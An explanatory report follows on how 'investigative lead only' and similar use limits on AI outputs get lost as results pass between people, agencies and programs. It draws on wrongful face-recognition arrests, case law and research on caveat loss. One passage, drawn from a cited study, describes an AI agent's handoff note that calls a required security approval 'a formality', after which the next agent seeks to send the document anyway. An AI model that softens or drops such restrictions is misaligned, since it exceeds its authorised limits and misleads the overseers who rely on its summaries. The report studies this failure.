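# Do use restrictions on AI outputs survive being passed on?

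## What a use-restriction label is and how it can fail

A use-restriction label is a short statement attached to a piece of information that limits what recipients may do with it. Many outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems carry one. Police departments circulate face search results labeled "investigative lead only". Judges in some US courts receive a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend, with a warning not to use it to decide how severe a sentence should be. Hospitals use triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue for a doctor to read, on the condition that nobody treats its alerts as a diagnosis. The person who acts on an output is often several steps removed from the person who first received it, and the label may be lost along the way.

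The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center, a state office that shares information among police agencies, requires a label of this kind. Under its *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022), staff must add a statement to every result they send to an outside agency, saying that the result is "only" an investigative lead and, in capitals, "NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION OF ANY SUBJECT". The clause requiring this statement itself refers to the result as an "identification". Detroit's police department adopted almost the same wording in 2019, according to the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota.

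In an invented example, a small-town detective asks the center to search a still from a shop camera. The software ranks photographs in a database by their similarity to the still, and an analyst sends back the best candidate match, meaning a face that looks similar, with the statement printed underneath. The detective writes "Facial recognition hit, R. Cole" in the case notes. A colleague takes over the case, works from those notes, and states in an application for an arrest warrant that investigators have identified the man in the footage as R. Cole. A judge approves the application, and officers arrest Cole. The judge never saw the center's report, which is still in the file with its warning intact.

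The judge had to decide whether the police had probable cause, which the US Constitution requires for an arrest. Probable cause means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. That is far less than proof beyond reasonable doubt, but more than a resemblance. In guidance quoted by the ACLU of Minnesota, the International Association of Chiefs of Police describes a face recognition result as "a strong clue, and nothing more", which officers must corroborate.

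The people, organisations and programs between the search and the arrest form a decision chain. A handoff occurs whenever one of them passes on the output or their own account of it; Cole's case has four. The use limit is the restriction on what the output may be used for, by whom, or with what further checks. The label is the words or data field stating that limit. The limit applies even if the label is missing. In Cole's case, the match was still only a lead when the judge signed, whether or not the judge knew it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Facts Without Rules*, a study of AI systems that pass messages to one another. In one of their examples, the rule is that a coordinator should not learn of somebody's appointment with an immigration lawyer, and the words stating it are "do not mention the appointment".

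### Limits on weight, purpose and audience

A "lead only" label lets an output carry some evidential weight, but not enough to justify the final step alone. Under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition Impact and Use Policy* (2026), a possible match "serves as a lead for additional steps", and the investigator must establish probable cause with other corroborating evidence before making an arrest. Such a limit is only as good as the further checks it requires. Face search software picks out people who look like the culprit, and the ACLU of Maryland argued in a letter on Maryland's policy that a lineup held after a search is not independent evidence, because a false match will often bias the witness.

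"Not for diagnosis" limits what an output may be used for, so someone can break the restriction whether or not the output is accurate. Suppose stroke triage software raises no alert, and a doctor concludes from this that the patient has not had a stroke. The doctor has used the software for a task outside its clearance, even if the patient turns out to be well. One reason for such limits is that software that sorts a queue well may not be good at ruling out disease.

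A limit on audience restricts who may learn the information at all. Wang and colleagues give the example of a detail marked "for the scheduler only". Someone who declines a meeting by saying "I have a conflict at that time" may be going to therapy or a court hearing. The scheduler may need to know which, but the other people at the meeting do not. The information is not in doubt, so better evidence would not lift the limit. A breach is also hard to repair, because a colleague can't be made to forget a diagnosis the way a court can later discount a weak match.

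The scheduler in that example may be a program. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, write summaries and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes actions over many steps, such as sending emails or editing files. The model works from the text in its context window, which is the limited amount it can take in at once. When a second agent takes over a task, it often starts from a summary that the first one wrote rather than the full record. In the systems that Wang and colleagues study, the second agent has no access to the original conversation, so it cannot recover a rule that the summary left out. In Cole's case, the colleague who drafted the application could have recovered the rule by opening the center's report or telephoning.

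### Four questions about any label

For any output that passes along a decision chain, four questions locate the point at which its limit gave way:

1. Did the label survive the handoff, in its original words or an equivalent? This is retention.
2. Did the recipient read it?
3. Did it change what the recipient did? A label that does so has force.
4. Did a rule or a program block the forbidden use, whatever the recipient thought of the label? This is enforcement.

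In Cole's case, the label survived the first handoff but disappeared at the second, when the detective wrote down a candidate match as a "hit". The second and third questions therefore never arose for the judge. Nothing enforced the restriction at any stage. A records system could have done so by blocking any warrant application that rested on a face match until the officer entered separate evidence. This would have stopped the application even if every officer regarded the warning as boilerplate. But the system would have needed to detect that the name came from a face search, so a blocking program also depends on some information surviving the handoffs, even if it is only a code in a data field.

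If the colleague instead copies the center's warning word for word into the application but offers no other evidence, and the judge reads the warning and signs anyway, the label is fully retained but has no force. The ACLU of Maryland makes a similar complaint. It points out that such warnings have long been standard on the lead reports police receive, and judges that without clearer rules they are ineffective at preventing wrongful arrests.

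A milder version of the same failure occurs between agents. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which a reviewing agent finds that a document may not go to an outside party because a security approval is missing. The handoff note mentions the approval but calls it "a formality" to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but still asks to send the document. Read strictly, this label also failed the first question, since "formality" does not mean "required". But anyone who checked retention by searching the note for the word "approval" would have recorded a success.

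### Why the caveat goes missing

March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, call this general pattern uncertainty absorption. People close to the evidence draw a conclusion and pass it on without the evidence or the doubts behind it. Recipients then have little to check the conclusion against and must decide how far to trust the sender. Some of this is unavoidable, because a judge cannot go through every photograph in a database. But it shifts the real decision to the person who draws the conclusion. In Cole's case, the detective who wrote "hit" had in effect made the identification.

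In 2002 US intelligence agencies produced an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. A RAND retrospective, cited in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025), found that the executive summary left out qualifiers that were in the report, and that officials treated the conclusions "increasingly definitively" as the draft moved up the chain of command. In personal finance, the "4% rule" for retirement savings began as a descriptive finding in a 1994 paper, whose author warned that the data were unrepresentative and later expressed surprise at how quickly people had dropped the warning.

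Graeber and colleagues measured how much of a caveat disappears compared with the claim it qualifies, which cases like these cannot show. In online experiments with more than 5,000 participants, some listened to a one-minute forecast about an economic variable and then recorded a voice message passing it on. Their bonus depended on how closely the message's effect on other people's beliefs matched the original's. The researchers separately varied whether the forecast was for a rise or a fall and whether it sounded reliable, based on the speaker's confidence, credentials and stated evidence. A second group heard either the originals or the retold versions.

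Switching the forecast from low to high moved beliefs about its content by 1.37 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) among people who heard the originals and by 0.88 among people who heard a retelling, a loss of roughly a third. Switching the forecast from unreliable to reliable moved beliefs about its reliability by 1.18 standard deviations in the originals and by 0.12 after retelling, a loss of about 90 percent. Retelling made unreliable forecasts more credible and reliable ones less so, and people who heard the retold versions gave both about the same influence.

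Graeber and colleagues conclude that reliability mostly fails to come to mind while people are retelling something. A reminder on the recording screen to communicate both the forecast and its reliability removed the gap. Paying speakers equally for both only narrowed it, to about 30 percent loss for the content and 70 percent for the reliability. Lack of room does not explain the gap, since the longest tenth of the retellings were about as long as the originals and fewer than 30 percent of them mentioned reliability. When asked afterwards, speakers remembered the forecast's reliability as well as people who had just heard it did, and on average they rated reliability as no less important to pass on than the forecast itself. The researchers suggest two reasons why it fails to come to mind. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, people who asked for information almost never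 asked how reliable it was. Phrases about reliability also tend to be generic ("maybe", "I'm quite sure"), which makes any particular one harder to recall.

If that second reason is right, official labels are poorly suited to survive being passed on, since a warning that reads the same on every report is about as generic as possible. The experiments do not test this directly. Members of the public retold a forecast aloud, once, which is harder than copying from a printed page, as a police officer can. Reliability is also not quite the same as a use limit. It is closest to a limit on evidential weight, and the results are a poor guide to audience limits, where the recipient has no reason to doubt the information.

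### Losses over several handoffs

Even a modest chance of losing the label at each handoff adds up over a long chain. If every handoff retains the label with probability *r*, and the handoffs are independent, the label survives *n* of them with probability *r*ⁿ. If *r* were 0.8, an invented figure, the label would survive four handoffs, the number in Cole's case, with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. It would survive ten about one time in nine. For the label to survive four handoffs 90 percent of the time, each would have to retain it with probability 0.974. These figures cover retention only, and some recipients who get the label will not read it or will not act on it.

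The weak assumption is that handoffs are independent. In real chains, a label's survival at one handoff is probably a strong clue to its survival at the next, because the same causes operate at every step. If people tend not to think of reliability when they retell something, the detective and the colleague will both leave it out for the same reason. If the warrant form has no box for the source of a name, every officer who fills it in meets the same obstacle.

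Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all police departments use forms that always carry the label forward, while the other half retain it at each handoff with probability 0.6. Average retention at the first handoff is still 0.8. After four handoffs, the label always survives in the first group but survives with probability 0.13 in the second. The average is about 0.56, well above the 0.41 that a uniform retention rate of 0.8 would give. This average doesn't show that all of the loss occurs in half of the departments.

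Dependence between handoffs can also lower the figure. Wording that has already softened is easier to drop. For example, "not a positive identification" becomes "possible match", then "match", and whoever receives "match" has no caveat left to pass on. If retention falls from 0.8 at the first handoff to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 at the next three, the label survives about 17 percent of the time. Chains of agents may be especially prone to shared causes, since the same language model can write every summary and may leave out the same kinds of phrase each time. A shared cause allows a shared remedy, such as a reminder that a form or prompt repeats at every handoff. The on-screen reminder in the voice-message experiment was one line of text.

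## Arrests after a face match passed between agencies

In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber, at his home in Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant in a town more than 300 miles away. Dillon says he had never been there. His name came from a face search that one police agency ran for another, and the warning that such results are only leads seems to have been lost the first time the result was passed on.

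Dillon sued in June 2026. The fullest account of his case is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed that July. It gives only his side, which no court had tested when it was filed. Several of its claims rest on "information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff thinks they are true but cannot yet document them.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day, an officer obtained two pictures of the man from the restaurant's cameras. Dillon alleges that the officer took them by photographing a computer screen with a phone, and that the face in them was low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Scott O'Connell, who led the investigation for the Jacksonville Beach police, put images of the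 man into a bulletin asking nearby agencies for help. According to the complaint, his department's rules did not require him to mention image quality.

James Walters, a sergeant at the separate Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran the bulletin's pictures through a face recognition program. On December 15 he emailed O'Connell, whose notes record that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". Dillon alleges that Walters did not disclose how many candidates the program had returned, what the others scored or how poor the image was, and that the email did not warn that the result was only a lead. He makes these allegations on information and belief, so the email itself could still disprove them.

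The percentage made the missing warning matter more. A similarity score measures how close the program's numerical descriptions of two faces are, not the probability that the faces belong to one person. To use invented numbers, if a database holds 30 million faces and one innocent person in a million scores 93 or higher against a given picture, about 30 innocent people would reach that score. If the culprit is in the database and reaches it too, each of the 31 has roughly a 3 percent chance of being the culprit before any other evidence is considered. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone who reaches that score is innocent.

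O'Connell's department had a written use limit, but it covers only FACESNXT, a search system that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for agencies across Florida. The department's general order describes FACESNXT results as "strictly investigative leads" and directs officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination". The amended complaint does not name the program Walters used. The first version, the ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), named the Pinellas system and listed the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but Dillon's lawyers dropped both in July. If Walters used another program, O'Connell may have had no written rule about the result.

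The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office also knew that a face recognition hit alone is not probable cause. Its sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said publicly that he would probably "kick you out of my office" if an officer offered him one as probable cause. Dillon alleges that the office nevertheless had no written policy requiring staff to attach a warning to results they sent to other agencies.

The Pinellas office responded to the first complaint in June, while it was still a defendant. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) quotes its statement that its training is "unequivocally clear" that the system is "an investigative tool only", that results are never "matches", and that an officer must establish probable cause by independent means. The office placed liability solely on any officer who did otherwise. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful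 arrest* reported that the office also pointed to an agreement requiring Jacksonville Beach to send officers for training before they could use the system.

This states the limit well, but the training is required only for people who log in, and on Dillon's account O'Connell never logged in to anything and just received an email. Pinellas also does not appear to have checked what happened to its results. The Perpetual Lineup (2016), a Georgetown Law study of police face recognition, reports that the Pinellas sheriff answered "No, not really" when asked whether his office audited searches for misuse.

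O'Connell telephoned Dillon on the afternoon the email arrived. Dillon denied everything and said he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He alleges that O'Connell never recorded the call in the case file. In January another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, including Dillon's. She had been busy on the night and had not seen or heard the whole encounter, but she knew the man as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Nobody showed the girl any photographs. Two days later an analyst reported that no licence plate reader in the county had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the date of the incident.

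The case was then inactive for six months. When O'Connell applied for a warrant on July 31, 2024, he repeated the sentence about the 93% match and added that the manager had chosen "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". He left out his department's rule about leads, the state of the images, the plate search, and Dillon's denial and scar. He also left out that the manager had called the man a regular and that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

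So the judge in this case, unlike the one in the invented Cole case, could see that the name came from software. That information was passed on at every handoff, but the limit on how the match could be used was lost along the way. The deputy who arrested Dillon on August 26 had even less information than the judge. When Dillon and his wife protested, he told them, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

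Dillon's lawyers allege that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has passed on results in this way before and since. In 2015 one of its analysts sent officers the photograph and criminal history of Willie Allen Lynch as the likely seller of $50 worth of crack cocaine, although the program had rated the match as low confidence. In 2026 the office reported an "85% match" to Jalil Richardson, who was at work 400 miles away at the time of the crime. If those accounts are right, the label was lost because of how the office reported results, and better note-taking by O'Connell would not have restored it.

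### Kimberlee Williams and the bank's memo

Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent about six months in jail in 2021 over withdrawals from banks in Maryland, a state she had never visited. In her case, the face search took place outside the police. Someone had impersonated customers at SunTrust and Truist branches in three Maryland counties in December 2019 and January 2020. A SunTrust fraud investigator obtained security camera stills, and someone who responded to an alert on Crimedex, a network where investigators share such pictures, suggested Williams.

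The documents that followed appear in two letters the ACLU wrote on her behalf in April 2026 to the police chiefs of Montgomery County (ACLU, 2026) and Anne Arundel County (ACLU, 2026).

| Document | How the writer accounted for the name |
|---|---|
| Bank memo to Montgomery County police, March 3, 2020 | The alert response "suggested, using facial recognition software," Williams; a comparison of photos then "resulted in the identification" |
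| Bank memo to Anne Arundel and Prince George's County police, March 13 | "the impostor was recognized as Kimberlee Williams", a suspect in an earlier case at the bank |
| Anne Arundel police report, April 1 | The same words, copied from the memo |
| Email from a Montgomery detective, April 20 | He was "unsure how" the bank had identified her and wanted "a separate verification" |
| Montgomery application for charges, signed by a second detective | "The bank investigator developed Williams as the suspect" |

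Within ten days, the bank had stopped mentioning the software. The wording that replaced it, "a suspect in previous Truist Bank case", was worse than an omission, because a detective in Anne Arundel would naturally take it to mean that a separate inquiry had also led to Williams, when both memos relied on the same search.

None of the wording the ACLU quotes amounts to a "lead only" label, so there is no evidence that police ever saw one. Whoever ran the search may have received a warning with the result, but the bank's memo did not identify that person. Montgomery's detectives learned where the name came from, and one of them realized on his own that it needed checking. His colleague signed the application without mentioning the software. The Anne Arundel detective had neither the label nor the name's origin. She received a copy of the April 20 email after writing her report but more than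 a year before the arrest.

Detectives in both departments compared photographs of the thief with old arrest photographs of Williams and decided she was the thief. They also noted earlier arrests for bad cheques. In June 2021 guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the Maryland warrant during a routine identity check, while Williams was helping her daughter deliver food. Prosecutors in the three counties dropped their cases one after another, the last in December. These letters are advocacy, and a court is unlikely to test their claims because the time limit for a lawsuit has passed. But the wording in the table comes from the bank's and the police's own documents.

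Neither department had a face recognition policy at the time. Montgomery County's current policy requires a warning on "all MCPD results", meaning results of the department's own searches. It does not address searches by outsiders, so the bank's memo would still arrive without a warning today. The ACLU wants the department not to rely on outside searches at all. That would have helped in Montgomery but not in Anne Arundel, where the detective had no indication that the name came from a face search.

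### Angela Lipps and two neighbouring departments

Angela Lipps's case is unusual because two police departments had the same lead and made opposite decisions about it. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar fraud and ran fake IDs from that case through their own software, according to Ratanpal (2026) in *Fargo-Moorhead News*. The software was Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures, many of them scraped from the internet, according to A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026).

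West Fargo's police chief later said, in remarks quoted in Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), that the search had turned up a "potential suspect with similar features" to Lipps, and that his department had sent Fargo this "intelligence information". A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and Tennessee driver's licence photograph, and she became a suspect. US marshals arrested her in Tennessee on July 14, 2025. KVRR's *Fargo city leaders prepare for possible lawsuit over mistaken identity* reported that her lawyer found bank records placing her at home at the time. The case ended on Christmas Eve.

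West Fargo never charged her. Its police considered the software's identification insufficient by itself, according to the radio station KSJB, citing the television station WDAY. In the chief's later description, the message to Fargo included a caveat ("potential", "similar features"), though the actual wording may have been blunter. If Fargo did receive that caveat, it limited how West Fargo, which ran the search, used the result but not how Fargo used it.

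Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, a policy that may postdate the arrest, officers send search requests to approved intelligence centers and document them in the investigative report. A result volunteered by a neighbouring city does not go through this procedure. Reason reported that Fargo's police chief, who later admitted mistakes in the investigation, said his department "would not have allowed" the technology. Its detective still acted on the result. Lipps is now pursuing a lawsuit.

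### Why a lineup after a face search proves little

Each of these investigations included a second step that looked like corroboration but added little. The reason is easier to see by comparison with an ordinary lineup. There, police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to looks, such as a fingerprint, and place that person's photograph among those of "fillers", people they know to be innocent. If the suspect is also innocent, there is no particular reason for them to resemble the culprit, so a mistaken witness may well pick a filler.

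A face search removes that protection. An innocent candidate is in the lineup because software found a resemblance to the culprit. Police usually choose fillers who look like the candidate, so the fillers resemble the culprit only indirectly. A good memory of the culprit's face may therefore make a witness more likely to pick the candidate. As Dillon's lawyers put it, the witness's choice "merely repeats" the software's match.

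Suppose a suspect has a 10 percent chance of being guilty before the lineup, and a witness would pick a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10 percent of the time, a pick is six times as likely when the suspect is guilty, so it raises the chance of guilt from 10 percent to 40. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50 percent of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt to only about 12 percent. An application that reports "the witness selected photograph two" would read the same in both cases.

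The manager in Dillon's case had seen the man several times, which would normally make her more reliable than a witness who saw him once. But his repeat visits should have counted against the match, since someone who lives more than 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular. Dillon also objects that the manager saw all six photographs together after seeing them one at a time, which let her compare them. Showing them only one at a time would have improved the lineup, but it would still have depended on the search.

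Detectives who compare the pictures themselves, as in the Williams and Lipps cases, are less able than a witness to judge a match, because they never saw the culprit in person and already know which answer would advance the case. Dillon's lawyers put the average error rate of professional face examiners on simulated search tasks at about 30 percent.

By the ACLU's count, police had shown a witness a photo lineup in more than half of the fifteen known US wrongful arrests that followed face searches, including that of Robert Williams in Detroit. In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), a federal court in Michigan accepted that a falsely matched person is likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup. Indiana bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect found through face recognition until they have other evidence that the person committed the crime.

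### False and missing facts in a warrant application

A judge deciding on a warrant normally hears only from the police, so the law has to deal with misleading applications. The leading case is *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). Officers had sworn that they spoke personally with two men about the clothes Franks usually wore. Franks offered to show that neither man had spoken to them, and that anything the men had told another officer was "somewhat different" from what the application said.

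The US Supreme Court held that a defendant can challenge such a statement, but must first make a substantial showing that it is false and that the officer knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth, not that the officer was merely careless. If the defendant proves this at a hearing, the court strikes the false statement and decides whether the rest shows probable cause. If it doesn't, the warrant is void and prosecutors can't use the evidence it produced. Lower courts apply a similar test to omissions by adding the missing facts and deciding whether the application would still show probable cause. They also use this test in damages suits like Dillon's.

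The federal appeals court that covers Maryland treats an officer as reckless if he had "obvious reasons to doubt the accuracy of the information he reported". The ACLU argues that Montgomery County's application against Williams meets that standard because the detective who signed it had read the bank's memo. The application left out the face search, which an unknown person ran using unknown software and an unknown image. Once the search is included, little supports the application besides the detective's own look at the photographs and an old arrest in another state.

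Dillon's case is closer. Adding the plate search would not change much, because he could have travelled in another car. The distance, combined with the manager's remark about a regular customer, is more damaging to the application. But probable cause is a low standard, and a judge who treats her "100%" as independent evidence might still find it in the corrected version. The outcome may depend on the lineup and whether the court accepts that the software had in effect determined the answer.

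*Franks* has a weakness as protection for a use limit because it applies after the arrest and depends on the defendant finding out what the application left out. The phrase "developed as the suspect" gives a defendant no hint that there was a face search.

### Relying on another officer's conclusion

US law also lets police act on conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them. In *United States v. Ventresca* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted that an officer applying for a warrant may rely on what fellow officers in the same investigation observed. In *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971), it held that officers who hear a radio bulletin may assume that the colleague who issued it had grounds. Police could hardly work without relying on each other in this way. The deputy in Fort Myers had a warrant that looked valid, and he had no duty to reinvestigate a case from the other end of the state.

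But being allowed to rely on a conclusion does not make the conclusion sound. Whiteley won because the sheriff who issued the bulletin had never shown a judge enough evidence, and passing the request to other officers could not fix that. *United States v. Hensley* (1985) applies the same reasoning to wanted flyers, so the legality of a stop depends on what the officers who issued the flyer knew. The court also said in *Franks* that police cannot protect a deliberate falsehood from challenge by having a colleague who believes it sign the application. A candidate match is therefore still only a lead in law, however many officers repeat it, but in practice each officer can reasonably assume that someone earlier in the chain had more evidence.

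The bank investigator in Williams's case was not a police officer, so his memo counts as a tip from an informant. Under *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), one of the main things a judge weighs about a tip is how the informant came to know it, which the word "developed" concealed.

The Jacksonville Beach police responded to criticism of Dillon's arrest by saying that they send all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office and that it is "solely their decision" whether to go forward. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Malley v. Briggs* (1986). It held that a judge's signature on a warrant does not protect an officer from a damages suit if any reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the application lacked probable cause.

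## Arrests in police departments whose own rules said lead only

The email that named Robert Dillon seems to have reached the investigating officer without its warning. In Detroit, police received the warning with the match and still arrested the wrong man. In Florence, Kentucky, a detective is being sued over an arrest allegedly based only on a match, against his department's written policy. Police in Reno, Nevada, had no written policy, but the officer in a 2023 case there has since testified that he needed corroboration for the arrest and did not have it.

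### Robert Williams and the warning on the lead report

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security footage was poorly lit, and the thief wore a hat and never looked straight at the camera. Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner for the Michigan State Police, searched the state's database with a still and picked Robert Williams, who was not the thief, from hundreds of possible matches. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her later testimony that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern".

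Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2020 that the lead report Coulson sent to Detroit had a warning in bold capitals at the top that the document was not a positive identification or probable cause for arrest. So the warning survived the handoff between the two agencies.

According to a 2023 complaint by Williams's ACLU lawyers, the Detroit detective, Donald Bussa, did not check where Williams had been at the time of the theft, and nobody took statements from people who had been in the shop. Bussa arranged a photo lineup for a security consultant who had never seen the thief in person and already knew that software had produced the lead. While Bussa stood a few feet away, she compared six photographs with a still from the footage Coulson had used, in effect repeating Coulson's comparison without Coulson's training.

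Bussa's warrant request mentioned a face recognition "hit". The lawyers allege that he left out that the consultant was not an eyewitness, that the hit was on an expired driving licence, and that the search had produced no hit on Williams's current one. A magistrate signed the warrant, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. No trial tested these claims, but Detroit's police chief at the time called the work "clearly sloppy, sloppy".

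Bussa could have believed that a lineup satisfied the warning, because the warning called for further investigation and a lineup is a form of it. Nothing on the report defined how good the extra evidence had to be or required it to be independent of the search.

Detroit's police used face recognition for about two years without a policy, according to Deadline Detroit's *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down*. They adopted their lead-only policy in September 2019, after Coulson's search but before the arrest. In February 2023, with that policy in force, Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. These officers had also gone from a face search to a lineup. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, reports that Detroit's police chief then acknowledged that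 this sequence can taint the lineup.

### The limits Detroit accepted in 2024

Williams settled his lawsuit in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and agreed to new rules. They are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and they define what the old warning left open:

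- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must ensure that reliable, independent evidence already points to the suspect. A face recognition lead alone does not count.
- The lineup may not contain an image that came from the search. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and nobody may mention face recognition to the witness.
- An officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect must present the photographs one at a time.
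- A lead and a lineup pick together are not enough for an arrest or a warrant request. Police need "additional independent reliable evidence".

The ban on the search image would not have changed Williams's lineup, because Bussa used a newer photograph of him, and a lookalike resembles the culprit in any photograph. The first rule matters more because it would have prevented the lineup. Detectives also can no longer request a search for shoplifting, only for a serious violent crime or a first-degree home invasion.

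The rules also keep the label attached by requiring detectives to include the lead report, with its warning, in any warrant request for the person it names. The warning is longer and more specific than before, and explains, for example, that a result is always false when the culprit's photograph is not in the database. The report must also list the defects of the searched image and the dates of any other photographs of the person named that are in the database. A magistrate reading such a report on Williams could have seen that a newer licence photograph existed and asked why the software had not picked it.

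Two commanding officers must approve the request in writing before it goes to prosecutors. The form has tick boxes for the further evidence, such as a DNA match, a fingerprint hit or phone records. A detective could tick the "Witness Statements" box for a lineup pick that does not count under the rules, so the safeguard depends on the commanders checking the evidence itself. Violations are major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal.

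The rules also cover handoffs to other agencies. An outside department that wants Detroit to run a search must first sign an agreement and acknowledge the lead-only statement. Detroit must suspend requests from any agency that breaks the rules.

The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and until then the department may not propose weakening the protections. The evidence on compliance so far is mostly counts of searches. Detroit ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, the 2025 figure is 91 percent lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. An ACLU lawyer told BridgeDetroit that the stricter policies were having "the intended impact", though he wants the number to be zero. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, but the counts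 do not show how detectives handled the leads they got.

### Jason Killinger's identity documents

The Reno case involved no warrant or lineup. In September 2023, a casino's face recognition system flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on its property. Security staff stopped him and called the police. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a Nevada driving licence that met the federal Real ID standard and showed his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer, Richard Jager, arrested him for trespassing.

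Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager called his sergeant about the conflict, and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. Jager said he suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the state motor vehicle department. The check that a lead-only limit requires before an arrest was therefore left until afterwards, and Jager explained away good evidence to preserve the match.

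In a deposition on January 22, 2026, Jager took full responsibility, according to Killinger's amended complaint. He testified that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that this one had none. He also testified that the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, and he has said he made such arrests up to hundreds of times. The department had no written policy on the technology. Filings by the city's lawyers suggest that officers thought the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked the casino to help identify suspects.

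Jager has since attended a training session and says he would not make the same decision again. This is weak evidence that training works, because he was also being sued by then. But it fits his account that nobody in the department had told him a match was only a lead. In March 2026 a federal judge allowed Killinger to add a claim against the city over its training. If he wins that claim, the city will have to pay, and the city is the body that could change the custom.

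### Alain Vizcay Osorio and Florence's written policy

Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He is suing the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to his complaint, Florence's policy allows police to use face recognition only for leads, not to establish identity on its own.

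On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had given "a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio.

Kilmer had argued for qualified immunity on the ground that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. The doctrine protects officials from damages unless existing law made it clear that their conduct was illegal. Meredith held that it does not protect Kilmer at this preliminary stage, when the judge takes Osorio's account as true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still win once the court considers the evidence.

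Breaking a department's policy is not in itself a constitutional violation, so Osorio would not win his case on the written rule alone, but the rule may help him show what a competent Florence officer should have known. It is unclear whether anyone in the department was enforcing it. The Washington Post found four cases in which Florence police arrested people after a match without independent corroboration. The newspaper did not name the four, so Osorio may be one of them. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, responded that "we have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods".

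### Why a weak second step protects the officer

Woodruff also sued the officer who prepared the request for her arrest warrant, and she lost. In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but held that Woodruff had not shown a lack of probable cause, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reported. The carjacking victim had picked her from the lineup, and the officer did not immediately know of evidence that would have ruled her out as an accomplice. Her lawyer said he would appeal.

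The main difference from Osorio's case is that lineup. Two trial court rulings, one of them preliminary, do not settle the law. But if other judges follow them, detectives who act on a match alone will risk paying damages, and they will be fairly safe if they first build a lineup around the match. The threat of a lawsuit would then encourage detectives to run these lineups, even though they add little evidence.

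Written policies can have the same gap. In St. Louis, the policy warned officers that face recognition results "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". Detectives there searched with a blurry still of a man in a hood and a surgical mask who had taken part in an assault on a security guard, and Christopher Gatlin was one of the results. They then showed a lineup to the guard, who had told them that a brain injury had left him remembering almost nothing. He first pointed to another man, then chose Gatlin after a detective prompted him. Because of that identification, the match was formally not the sole basis for the arrest. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge eventually threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case.

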